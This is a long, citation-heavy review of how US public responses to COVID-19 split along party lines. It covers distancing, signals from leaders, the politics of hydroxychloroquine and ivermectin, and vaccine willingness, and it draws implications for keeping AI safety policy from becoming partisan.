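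Barbalat and Franck (2022), in *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens’ mobility*, found that people in Republican areas moved about more as official restrictions became stricter and as time passed, but less when deaths from the virus rose. This suggests that Republicans responded to visible danger and resisted rules, although the result cannot show what anyone was thinking. The pattern Allcott and colleagues found did not hold up in one of their checks, which covered only the more Republican half of counties, where Trump had won at least about 66% of the vote.

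Van Bavel, Pretus and colleagues (2023) go further in their research review, *The Costs of Polarizing a Pandemic*, concluding that politics polarized every phase of the pandemic, including judgments of risk, distancing, mask wearing and vaccination. The studies of 2020 mostly support this conclusion if "polarized" includes gaps of a few points. Van Bavel and colleagues also argue that the American death toll was largely preventable and due in large part to polarization, but the distancing studies don't establish that. In April the party gap was only about a fifteenth as large as the fall in visits. Allcott and colleagues estimated the cost of the parties' different perceptions of risk at $2.7 billion a year, or about $8 per person. But that estimate holds total distancing fixed and counts only the cost of Democrats doing more of it and Republicans less. It leaves out deaths that more distancing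 overall would have prevented, and any harm from weaker state policies or refused vaccines. Most of the case for a large death toll from polarization therefore has to come from what happened after the spring of 2020.

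## Did leaders' signals cause the split?

Politicians' signals caused part of the split. The evidence is strongest for the weeks after mid-April 2020, when the parties drew further apart over lockdowns, and weaker for the gap that already existed in March. If prominent people in both parties back AI safety rules, that would probably prevent a similar split if leaders cause most of the division, but only delay it if the division comes from older differences among voters.

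Political scientists have long argued that people take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. In John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the public tends to agree when leaders of both parties agree, and to divide when they don't. Applied to the pandemic, the argument has four steps:

1. Republican and Democratic politicians say different things about the virus.
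2. News programs and social media carry those messages to each party's supporters.
3. Supporters learn from them what people on their side think.
4. Supporters act on it, for example by staying home less.

Leaders' signals can fail to take effect at any step between what politicians say and what their supporters do. Supporters may never notice that politicians differ, or they may give a pollster the party answer and then behave like everyone else. Supporters can also influence politicians, since politicians who want votes have reason to say what their supporters already believe.

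### What politicians said in early 2020

Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, studied what members of Congress tweeted about COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Democrats wrote more about threats to public health, personal safety and American workers. Republicans wrote more about China, businesses, blame and reopening the economy. According to *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*, the researchers could identify the author's party from the content of a tweet alone 76% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

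This measure's weakness is that it picks up any difference in wording. A member who writes about laid-off workers and one who writes about struggling shops may both take the virus seriously, and in March members of both parties were voting for the same relief laws. The 76% is therefore evidence that the parties stressed different things, but it doesn't measure how many Republicans in Congress were telling people not to worry.

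Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021), in *Meaningful messaging*, found that the parties also differed clearly in the tone of their congressional messages about the pandemic. Tone affected how much people reacted to a message and how far it spread. That supports the second step a little, because it means the differences reached an audience.

Democratic governors generally urged people to stay home earlier than Republican governors did. Grossman, Kim and colleagues (2020) read governors' tweets for *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention* and found that 16 Democratic governors had given this advice on social media by 21 March 2020, compared with 4 Republicans. The typical Democratic governor began giving it six or seven days before issuing a stay-at-home order, and the typical Republican only one day before. Republican governors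 also differed from one another, and those of Florida, Georgia and South Dakota posted no such advice before April.

### How people responded to their governor

Grossman and colleagues used phone locations to test whether people acted on the advice. The data covered 3,100 counties in March 2020 and recorded how long the typical phone in each county stayed at home each day. The researchers fitted an equation of this form:

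minutes at home = θ × (governor has urged people to stay home) + county effect + day effect + controls

After a governor's first message, people spent an extra 10.4 minutes a day at home, an increase of 1.7%, compared with counties whose governors had not yet sent one. This estimate controls for factors including cases, deaths and official orders. The formal orders increased time at home by about the same amount.

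The response depended on party in an unexpected way. In the first version of the paper, from April 2020, Grossman and colleagues estimated the effect separately for Republican and Democratic governors. If M is Trump's 2016 winning margin in a county, in tens of percentage points, then:

- under a Republican governor, extra minutes at home = 21.2 − 3.4 × M
- under a Democratic governor, extra minutes at home = 6.2 + 1.6 × M

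The table works these out for three kinds of county.

| County's 2016 result | Republican governor | Democratic governor |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won by 10 points | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Trump won by 29.5 points | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Trump won by 45 points | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |

Democratic counties responded most to Republican governors, so people were not simply following politicians from their own party. Grossman and colleagues suggest that people take a warning more seriously when it contradicts what the speaker's party has been saying, and in early March Trump and much of the conservative press were still playing the virus down. Strongly conservative counties responded least to Republican governors. When the researchers weighted counties by population, they found no effect in counties that Trump had won by more than 40 points. They call this a possible "backlash" against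 local Republicans who contradicted the national party.

The party comparison is less certain than the overall effect. Only 484 of the counties leaned Democratic, and in the first version the estimate for those counties as a group was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The upward slope under Democratic governors could also be chance. The estimate of the overall effect may itself be too high, because governors tended to speak up when alarm in their state was rising and workplaces were sending people home anyway.

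Differences between governors also can't explain most of the national gap. In the phone data of Allcott and colleagues, the gap was almost as wide between counties of the same state. So either the signals that divided people were national, or people in the same state responded differently to the same governor.

### Trump's "LIBERATE" posts

In *Elite Cues and Non-compliance*, Dickson and Hobolt treated Trump's "LIBERATE" posts of 17 April as a natural experiment, because he named three states and left out others under similar restrictions. They used daily location data from Meta and Google to compare how movement changed in the named states and elsewhere.

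After the posts, people in the three states' Republican-majority counties moved about more than people in Republican-majority counties elsewhere. Democratic-majority counties showed no such change. The researchers also could not attribute the result to a general revolt in states with Democratic governors. This is good evidence for the fourth step, since the people most likely to trust Trump were the ones who changed their behavior, within days.

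Dickson and Hobolt also found in FBI records that arrests for offenses such as assault, vandalism and disorderly conduct rose in the named states, and only among white Americans. They didn't know how the people arrested voted, so they used race as a stand-in for party, which they admit is crude.

Trump did not choose the three states at random. Michigan had already had its large protest, and he may have picked places where anger was growing. If so, some of the extra movement would have happened without him.

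Dickson and Hobolt describe a related study by Bisbee and Lee (2022) that covers a longer period and so depends less on those three states. Bisbee and Lee tracked changes in how seriously Trump treated the virus in his tweets, and found that movement rose in Republican-leaning counties when he posted against lockdowns.

### Two hosts on the same network

*Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn et al., 2020) compares two evening programs on Fox News to separate the programs' influence from what viewers already believed. The network's audience is largely conservative, but the hosts covered the virus differently. Tucker Carlson warned about it from early February, while Sean Hannity dismissed the danger at first and changed his tone gradually from late February to mid-March.

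In a survey of older Fox viewers, Hannity's audience changed their behavior several days later than other viewers, and Carlson's changed theirs earlier. Counties where Hannity's audience was larger relative to Carlson's by one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) had roughly 30% more cases in mid-March and just over 20% more deaths in late March. Because people who choose Hannity may be less cautious to begin with, the study also used sunset times. People watch more television after dark, so sunset times affect which program they see but have little to do with their opinion of the virus. This method also linked Hannity's program to more cases and deaths.

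The case figures come from a month when few people could get a test, so the percentages are rough. More important, the study compares two conservative audiences, so it shows that a trusted host can change what viewers do, but not how much of the gap between Republicans and Democrats came from television. Carlson's viewers acted early, so watching Fox did not by itself make people slow to respond.

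Right-wing news did not account for the party differences that Gadarian and colleagues measured in March 2020. But *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* (Levin, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found that a preference for partisan cable news helped explain why liberals and conservatives disagreed about treatments, while exposure to scientific research did not. The treatments had been in the news for much longer by then, and people may have needed that time to learn their side's position.

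### The same plan from different politicians

In real politics it is hard to know whether leaders or supporters changed position first. An experiment avoids that problem because the researcher decides who seems to have proposed a measure. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) describes one run in August 2020 with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

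Each person read one of two plans. One put public health first, with an 18-month lockdown and stricter rules, and the other put the economy first, with a 6-month lockdown and fewer rules. The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. People then rated the plan and its parts, such as distancing and contact tracing, from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support).

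People supported the same plan more when it seemed to come from their own side than from the other side. Plans from experts or a coalition had broader support than plans from one side. The pattern held across the seven countries, and the benefit of using experts or a coalition was greatest in Sweden. Flores and colleagues conclude that the United States was not unusually polarized in this respect, despite its two-party system and openly partisan television.

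Before showing anyone a plan, the researchers asked people how much they trusted and liked each group of politicians, also on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, each extra point of warmth toward the proposer went with 0.20 points more support for the plan, and with 0.25 points in the United States. Someone with the warmest feelings would therefore rate a plan about 1.2 points higher than someone with the coldest, or 1.5 points higher in the United States. That is a sizable difference on a seven-point scale, although these feelings explained only about 4% of the variation in support that the other factors left unexplained. The researchers did not assign the feelings at random, so this part of their result is a correlation.

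The experiment shows that a leader's name can divide people over a measure, but the real signals of 2020 may have worked differently. The plans were invented, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting one. The survey was also done in August, when many Americans already knew which party wanted more restrictions. Asking about politicians first may have made people think in partisan terms, though the researchers note that American studies without such questions found effects of similar size. Politicians also publicly criticized real health officials, while no one argued against the experts in the experiment.

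### Other explanations for the gap

Affective polarization, or dislike of the other party, was high long before the virus arrived. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs* (Druckman, Klar et al., 2020) measured it before the pandemic, so arguments about lockdowns cannot have caused the dislike it recorded. In the experiment, some people judged how "the United States" had responded to COVID-19 and others judged how Trump had. Answers to the two questions were similar among people who strongly disliked the other party but differed among less hostile people. A Democrat who strongly disliked Republicans could thus have thought badly of the national response without any signal from a Democratic politician.

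A companion study by the same group, *Affective polarization, local contexts and public opinion in America* (2021), surveyed the same people before and after the outbreak began. Those who had felt more hostile to the other party were more divided along party lines in their views of the pandemic and their responses to it. But even a hostile Republican had to learn from somewhere whether mask-wearing was associated with Democrats, so hostility probably worked mostly by making people more responsive to signals.

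Differences in local exposure explain some of the gap. The companion study found that hostility mattered less in places with severe outbreaks, which fits Barbalat and Franck's finding that people in Republican areas moved about less as deaths rose. But surveys and phone data from 2020 still showed party gaps after adjusting for cases and population density. Economic loss doesn't explain much either. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that, among 6,383 American adults, party predicted views of the threat and support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did.

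Republicans may also have distrusted government before any leader told them to, in which case politicians who attacked lockdowns were following their voters. The protests in Ohio support this view, since they began before Trump's posts and under a Republican governor. Responses to federal advice fit it less well. Under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, supporters of the president's party trusted the government more, which made them 4 to 10 percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, depending on the vaccine. In 2020 the same effect should have made Republicans more willing than Democrats to follow federal advice. In March Republicans did have a higher opinion of public health officials than Democrats did, yet they were already less worried and less careful. A general distrust of government can't explain that combination. A dislike of restrictions might, and so might a president who issued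 the official advice while hinting that it was overdone.

Leaders' signals may also have changed behavior less than they changed opinions. *A Relational Identity-Based Solution to Group Polarization* found that Republicans saw less risk than Democrats and were less supportive of restrictive policies. But party did not predict whether people intended to keep their distance or wear masks once the analysis adjusted for 12 other factors, including trust in science and knowledge of the virus. If party affected behavior partly by changing how much people trusted science, though, adjusting for trust would hide some of its influence.

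### Canada and Brazil

If leaders' signals divide the public, people should be less divided in a country whose leaders agree. Canada in early 2020 is the best-known example. For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues collected 33,142 tweets by members of the federal Parliament from 1 January to 28 March and read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. Members of all three main parties urged distancing and handwashing about equally often, and none of the tweets called the danger exaggerated.

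The Canadian public also seemed to agree. In a survey of 2,499 people on 2–6 April, supporters of the Liberals, the Conservatives and the left-wing New Democratic Party did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they kept their distance from others. People in towns that voted more heavily Conservative searched for "coronavirus" about as often as people in other towns. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* cites two further Canadian studies to support the contrast with the United States.

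A gap between left and right remained, however. On a 0-to-1 scale of how serious people thought the virus was, consistently left-wing Canadians scored 0.87 and consistently right-wing ones 0.71. Conservative politicians were not telling their supporters to relax, so the gap probably reflects people's general outlook, such as how they feel about government restrictions. Some of the American gap presumably has the same source, because American conservatives are mostly Republicans and liberals mostly Democrats.

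Differences in method and timing complicate the contrast between Canada and the United States. Merkley and colleagues adjusted for ideology when comparing Canadian parties, which removes part of any party difference. Gadarian and colleagues adjusted for many traits in their American survey, but not ideology. Adjusting for ideology would have made the American gap look smaller. When the Canadian survey took place, strong partisans in the United States also differed little in how much they had cut their contact with others, so the countries differed more in beliefs about the danger than in distancing. Merkley and colleagues did not expect the Canadian consensus to last by itself, and the parties later disagreed over vaccine mandates.

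Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, rejected public-health advice. He called COVID-19 a "little flu", joined rallies against restrictions and in April 2020 dismissed his health minister, who had supported distancing. Many state governors imposed restrictions anyway. According to *The Social Lives of Infectious Diseases*, official messages told Brazilians to carry on as normal, and Bolsonaro's supporters, including some physicians, ignored international health recommendations. In *More than Words*, the economists Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata used phone locations to compare Brazilian towns before and after Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the risk in March 2020. Distancing weakened in towns that had voted for him relative to other towns, mainly where people had more access to media. This fits the survey experiment by Flores and colleagues, in which support for a plan in Brazil too depended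 on whether the government or the opposition seemed to have proposed it.

Canada and Brazil make it less likely that the split was purely American. Brazil has many parties and no close equivalent of the divide between Fox News and MSNBC, yet Brazilians also divided along political lines when their president disputed the danger. Canada shows that right-wing voters can accept distancing when their own leaders support it.

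But comparing two countries can't establish a cause. Canada and Brazil also differed in wealth, trust in government, and how many people could afford to stay home. Canadian Conservatives may have backed distancing partly because their voters were already frightened, in which case public agreement led politicians to agree. Research outside North America and Europe is also scarce. A systematic review, *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found only nine eligible studies. None came from Latin America, and none followed people over time.

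Public divisions can also form without parties. *Asymmetric affective polarization regarding COVID-19 vaccination in six European countries* used a 2022 survey and found hostility between supporters and opponents of vaccination, with supporters more hostile. It measured dislike between people with different opinions on vaccination, whatever party they voted for. Agreement among politicians may therefore keep a dispute from following party lines without preventing hostility among the public.

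### How much of the split the signals explain

No study measures how much of the American party gap leaders caused. The gap in March 2020 doesn't show what it would have been without leaders' signals, because Trump had already been playing down the virus for weeks. His change of tone in mid-March offers a rough test. If Republicans were mainly following him, their concern should have risen faster than Democrats' once he declared an emergency. In Pew's surveys it rose equally in both parties, which suggests that events affected people's concern more than Trump did that month.

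Leaders' signals explain more of what happened next. Most of the growth in Pew's partisan gap between late March and May came from Republicans, during the weeks when Trump encouraged protests against governors' orders. By early May, 92% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately, according to an ABC News/Ipsos poll in *Political Identity Over Personal Impact*. Many Republican areas had seen few cases by then, and some of the shift would have happened anyway, but the timing and the evidence from Dickson and Hobolt suggest that Trump was one cause.

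The measured effects are small, such as 10 minutes a day at home after a governor's message, but most of these studies test one message or a few days of posts. Supporters heard similar messages for months, so the combined effect could be larger than any single study found. The evidence so far suggests that leaders' signals explain less than half of the gap that existed in March and a larger share of its growth that spring. The evidence on governors also suggests that one dissenting leader has limited influence. When Republican governors urged caution, people in Democratic counties responded, but those in the most conservative counties barely did.

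## Why did hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin become party markers?

Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin became party markers because politicians took sides on them before anyone had good evidence, and the dispute went on after the evidence arrived. Many Republicans wanted the drugs and health officials advised against them, the reverse of the dispute over masks. Both drugs were cheap, and a cheap cure would have made lockdowns, and later vaccines, seem less necessary. Some critics of the drugs also made mistakes and jokes that gave supporters a reason to distrust those critics.

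### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June 2020

Doctors use hydroxychloroquine against malaria and rheumatic diseases such as lupus. Early laboratory tests suggested that it could stop the new virus from infecting cells. In March 2020 a French team led by the microbiologist Didier Raoult reported that the drug cleared the virus from patients within days. The team compared 20 treated patients with 16 untreated ones. It left out six other treated patients, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024.

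The idea of treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine reached the White House quickly. According to *Expert Credibility and Sentiment in Infodemiology of Hydroxychloroquine’s Efficacy*, a conservative author tweeted about the drug on 9 March. A week later the Fox News host Laura Ingraham discussed it with Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist. On 18 March Tucker Carlson, who had warned his viewers about the virus early, interviewed a lawyer who was promoting the drug. The next day Trump called it a "potential game changer" at a White House briefing. In April he asked Americans what they had to lose by trying it, and in May he said he was taking it himself.

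On 28 March the FDA issued an emergency use authorization for hydroxychloroquine, which permits an unproven treatment during a public health emergency. It covered hospital patients and drugs from the national stockpile. Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine for any illness, and many did. *Association Between X/Twitter and Prescribing Behavior During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that new prescriptions in one large set of medical records peaked at 3,411 on 2 April, about six times the usual daily number before the first American case. The FDA warned against using the drug outside hospitals and trials on 24 April, and it revoked the authorization on 15 June.

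### The retracted paper and the trials

On 22 May *The Lancet* published a study of more than 96,000 patients in which those who took hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company run by one of the paper's authors. More than 100 scientists and clinicians questioned the figures in an open letter, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. The other three authors withdrew the paper in early June because Surgisphere would not give independent reviewers its full data (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide*).

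By then the paper had affected research. The World Health Organization paused its hydroxychloroquine trial for several days, and the British medicines regulator halted trials of the drug across the United Kingdom, including PRINCIPLE, which tested treatments on older or sicker people at home. Hobbs, Dorward and colleagues (2025) report in *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* that the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial had enrolled 413 of about 3,000 planned participants and never restarted. Seven of 190 people on the drug went to hospital, compared with 6 of 194 on usual care, too few to show whether the drug affected the risk of admission. The treated group felt better two days sooner, but everyone knew who was getting the drug, and only 24 participants had tested positive for the virus.

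This was a loss, because hydroxychloroquine's supporters argued that it worked only if taken early. But trials of early treatment continued elsewhere, and Hobbs and colleagues cite reviews of them that found no effect on deaths or hospital admissions.

The evidence on hospital patients came from RECOVERY, a British trial that did not depend on Surgisphere. Researchers randomly assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2020, *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*). After 28 days, 27.0% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 25.0% of the usual-care group had died, according to the review *Current COVID-19 treatments*. The difference could be due to chance, but a large benefit was very unlikely.

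Skeptics objected that RECOVERY's dose was too high, a complaint noted in *Repurposing Chloroquine Against Multiple Diseases With Special Attention to SARS-CoV-2*. RECOVERY gave patients 1,600 mg in the first six hours, while PRINCIPLE gave 400 mg a day. In *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021) combined 26 trials with 10,012 patients and found that the odds of death were 11% higher with hydroxychloroquine. Two trials with fairly high doses, including RECOVERY, dominate that figure, so it is weaker evidence about patients taking low doses at home.

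### Ivermectin's early studies and later trials

Ivermectin kills parasites in people and livestock. On 3 April 2020 an Australian laboratory reported that it stopped the virus from multiplying in cells, at concentrations far above those that normal doses produce in the blood. Later that month a preprint, a paper posted before other scientists have reviewed it, used Surgisphere's data to link ivermectin to fewer deaths. The preprint soon disappeared from the site that hosted it. The company's data, which could not be verified, were also used to discredit hydroxychloroquine.

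The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, recommended against ivermectin on 1 August 2020. On 13 November an Egyptian team posted a preprint claiming the drug was 90% effective. On 8 December the Senate's homeland security committee, chaired by the Wisconsin Republican Ron Johnson, heard a doctor, Pierre Kory, urge its use. The preprint site withdrew the Egyptian paper in July 2021 after a medical student found copied text and repeated patient records. Several reviews that combined small trials had relied on that paper, and their results weakened without it.

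Larger trials among people who were not in hospital took until 2022 or later to report.

| Trial | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER, Brazil (2022) | 1,358, ivermectin for three days or placebo | 14.7% on ivermectin and 16.3% on placebo went to hospital or spent over six hours in emergency care |
| ACTIV-6, United States (2022) | 1,591, ivermectin for three days or placebo | Typical recovery in 12 days on ivermectin and 13 on placebo |
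| ACTIV-6, higher dose (2023) | 1,206, ivermectin for six days or placebo | Typical recovery in 11 days in both groups |
| PRINCIPLE, United Kingdom (2024) | About 5,400, ivermectin for three days or usual care | Recovery about two days sooner on ivermectin, no clear effect on hospital admissions or deaths |

The small difference in TOGETHER could have been due to chance. Ivermectin's promoters said the doses were too low and treatment began too late. Partly in response, ACTIV-6 ran its second test at a higher dose for twice as long. PRINCIPLE's result is the most favorable to ivermectin, but its participants knew what they were taking, and the same trial had found a two-day gain for hydroxychloroquine. The placebo-controlled trials found a difference of at most one day.

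### Prescriptions in Republican and Democratic counties

Michael Barnett and colleagues at Harvard studied insurance claims from about 18.5 million adults between January 2019 and December 2020. They divided counties into four groups by the Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote and counted new prescriptions per 100,000 people for hydroxychloroquine, ivermectin and, for comparison, two similar drugs that nobody was promoting for COVID-19. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Political affiliation may have swayed prescribing of ineffective COVID drugs* (2022), prescribing of hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin did not differ with the county vote in 2019, and prescribing of the comparison drugs did not differ at any point.

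The pattern changed over the course of 2020:

- **March to June:** hydroxychloroquine prescriptions jumped everywhere. They were slightly higher in the less Republican counties, as the paper's discussion, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Predicting ivermectin and hydroxychloquine use by political affiliation* (2022), points out.
- **June to December:** after the FDA revoked the authorization, hydroxychloroquine prescribing ran at about double its 2019 level. The most Republican quarter of counties accounted for much of the rise, according to The Hospitalist.
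- **December:** ivermectin prescribing reached about seven times its 2019 level overall and more than nine times in the most Republican quarter. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, estimates in *Beyond the Curve* that the rate there was about three times that in the most Democratic counties.

The study covers people with private insurance or private Medicare plans, so it misses the uninsured and people on Medicaid. It also can't show whether patients asked for the drugs or doctors suggested them, or how any individual patient voted.

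In *Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19*, Madanay, McDevitt and Ubel (2022) compared 205 television markets up to July 2020 and found an earlier political difference. Prescription rates were similar before Trump's endorsement on 19 March. They then rose sharply everywhere, but each extra percentage point of Trump's 2016 vote was associated with about 2% more prescriptions a week. The two studies used different areas, elections and prescription records, and this one continued past the FDA's reversal. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. In both studies, most of the spring surge was common to Republican and Democratic areas.

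The timing suggests how the drug came to signal a political side. In April 2020, patients could take hydroxychloroquine without defying health authorities. Axfors and colleagues cite a group of 1,376 hospital patients in heavily Democratic New York City, 59% of whom received it. After June, asking for the drug meant rejecting the FDA's judgment and siding with President Trump, who still promoted it. In late July he shared a video of doctors who called it a cure, and social media companies removed the video. The removal probably kept some people from seeing a false claim, but it also gave the drug's supporters evidence for the belief that someone was hiding it from them.

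### The "horse" messages

Demand for ivermectin rose again in the summer of 2021. The CDC reported about 88,000 prescriptions in one week of August, compared with about 3,600 a week before the pandemic. Some people were also taking concentrated products made for livestock. On 21 August the FDA tweeted: "You are not a horse. You are not a cow. Seriously, y'all. Stop it."

The warning about animal products was sound, but most people who took prescribed ivermectin for COVID-19 were taking a human drug that the FDA had approved for parasites. The joke lumped them in with people swallowing horse paste. Journalists did the same. After the podcast host Joe Rogan said in September that he had taken ivermectin, people on CNN called it a horse dewormer. The network's medical correspondent, Sanjay Gupta, conceded on Rogan's show that they should not have. The Associated Press had to correct a report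 that 70% of recent calls to Mississippi's poison center were about ivermectin. About 2% were, and 70% of those involved animal products.

Three doctors, including the ivermectin promoter Paul Marik, sued the FDA in 2022. A federal appeals court let their case proceed in 2023, reasoning that Congress had authorized the agency to inform the public but not to give medical advice. The Spokesman-Review's *Tennessee pharmacies sell potent ivermectin, led by anti-vaccine doctor who’s taken ‘bucketloads’* reports that the FDA settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing and deleted the tweet. Many supporters treated the settlement as vindication, though no judge had ruled that ivermectin worked against COVID-19.

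Mockery can't have created the political divide over ivermectin, since prescriptions had already split politically by county eight months before the tweet. No study has measured how much it hardened the divide. It plausibly did, because someone who had taken ivermectin on a doctor's advice could no longer give it up after a failed trial without seeming to agree with the people who had laughed at them. The critics were right that the drugs didn't work, but most people can't judge a clinical trial for themselves, while the critics' other mistakes were easy to check.

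A pill is also less visible than a mask, so it marks a person's side mainly through what they say about it or ask their doctor for. People can believe in the drug without ever taking it. Timothy Caulfield, who studies health misinformation at the University of Alberta, told reporters that ivermectin had become an "ideological flag". He also blamed money, since people who trusted the drug for one illness were ready to buy it for others.

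### State laws on ivermectin, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Tennessee, where Republicans held a large majority in the legislature, became the first state to let pharmacies sell ivermectin without an individual prescription. Instead, a doctor signs an agreement with a pharmacy that works as a blanket prescription for its customers. A KFF Health News article in The Spokesman-Review confirmed that one doctor, Denise Sibley, had signed at least 10 of these agreements. Some pharmacies sell pills 10 or 20 times as strong as a standard tablet and advertise them for cancer or diabetes. The state's poison center took more than 60 calls about possible ivermectin poisoning in 2025, the most since 2021.

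Arkansas, Idaho and Louisiana had similar laws on over-the-counter ivermectin by July 2025 (Pharmacy Times, 2025). Texas followed in August, after a debate that ran along party lines (The Texas Tribune, *Bill making ivermectin an over-the-counter drug signed by Gov. Greg Abbott*, 2025). The bill's sponsor called it a matter of medical freedom. In May 2026 Iowa's Republican governor, Kim Reynolds, signed a health law that included over-the-counter ivermectin, with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, beside her (Iowa Public Radio, *Reynolds signs Iowa 'MAHA' law with Robert F. Kennedy Jr*, 2026). Ohio's Senate passed its own bill that November, mostly along party lines (Kasler, *Senate approves allowing Ohioans to get ivermectin without prescription*, 2026).

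Political support for ivermectin doesn't always mean that people can buy it. Texans for Vaccine Choice gathered 7,000 signatures for the Texas law allowing sales without a prescription, but by June 2026 the campaign group listed only 24 of the state's 8,159 pharmacies as selling the drug that way, according to HPPR's *Texas' big health priorities* (2026). This was partly because state agencies had been slow to write the rules.

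Bills introduced for 2026 in Kansas and Missouri would allow over-the-counter sales of both ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine (Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2429* (2026) and Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2594*). Ivermectin treats parasitic worms and hydroxychloroquine treats malaria and lupus, so there is little medical reason to put them in the same bill, but both were part of the political fight over COVID-19 treatments in 2020 and 2021.

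## How did vaccines become partisan after a Republican government funded them?

A Republican administration paid for the fastest vaccine development on record, yet Republicans ended up far less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated. They were already less willing in the spring of 2020, before a vaccine existed. The gap in willingness nearly closed that September, when many Democrats suspected Trump of rushing approval, and it reopened around the time he lost the election. In 2021, once there were enough doses for everyone, vaccination rates differed by party too. This is a reason to doubt that a party will keep supporting an AI safety measure because its own leaders started it.

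### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. Its goal was 300 million vaccine doses, with the first ready by January 2021. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

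A vaccine normally takes years because a company finishes one step before paying for the next. It tests the vaccine in animals, then in fewer than 100 people, then in a few hundred, then in thousands, and it waits for good results before producing large amounts. Many vaccines fail during testing, so a company that starts production early can lose a lot of money.

Warp Speed moved that risk to the government. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, and some combined trial phases or ran animal studies alongside human ones. The government also backed six vaccines based on three technologies, so that one failure would not end the program. One technology was messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. When manufacturers ran short of supplies, federal officials used the Defense Production Act to prioritize their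 orders, doing so for 18 contracts.

GAO found that all the companies still took the usual step of collecting early safety data from small groups before starting large trials. Their dependence on federal money varied. Moderna developed its vaccine with government scientists and funding, while Pfizer paid for its own development. In July 2020, Pfizer agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorized the vaccine.

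The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Each was about 95% effective in its trial, and the first Americans outside the trials got their shots on 14 December. The program missed its production goal. By the end of January 2021 the two companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the number they had contracted to deliver by the end of March.

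### Willingness by party in 2020

In a Pew survey that ended on 5 May 2020, 72% of Americans said they would definitely or probably get a vaccine. Among Republicans the figure was 65%, according to KOAA's *Only half of Americans would choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine*. By 8–13 September it had dropped to 51% overall, 58% among Democrats and 44% among Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). Willingness had fallen by about 20 points in both parties, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

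Republicans may already have been becoming less favorable toward COVID-19 vaccines while a Republican president was putting billions of dollars into them. *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy* (Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy, 2021) reports monthly surveys of a panel of Americans from March to August 2020, beginning with 1,018 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, Democrats' attitude to a COVID-19 vaccine started at 5.39 and stayed level, while Republicans' started at 4.57 and fell by about 0.09 a month. The panel was young and mostly Democratic, and the Republican decline was less than half a point in total.

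Gallup asked people whether they would take a free, FDA-approved vaccine if it were available right away. The table combines several of its reports.

| Survey dates | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Who moved since the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July–2 August 2020 | 81% | 47% | +34 | First reading |
| 14–27 September 2020 | 53% | 49% | +4 | Democrats down 28, Republicans up 2 |
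| 16–29 November 2020 | 75% | 50% | +25 | Democrats up 22, Republicans up 1 |
| 15 December 2020–3 January 2021 | 83% | 45% | +38 | Democrats up 8, Republicans down 5 |

Almost all the change in the table is among Democrats. Republicans' willingness to be vaccinated also changed, but between the dates of the first two rows. It had dropped to 37% by late August and recovered after Trump began to say that a vaccine could be ready by Election Day. Gallup suggests that the same claim may have made Democrats less willing.

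There were other reasons for doubt that month. AstraZeneca paused its trials in early September after a participant fell ill. Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would not take a vaccine on Trump's word alone, and Gallup lists her remark among the possible causes of the decline. YouGov also found a sudden drop among Democrats, from 53% to 40% in mid-September. In Pew Research Center's September survey, 86% of Democrats but also 69% of Republicans were more worried that approval would move too fast than too slowly.

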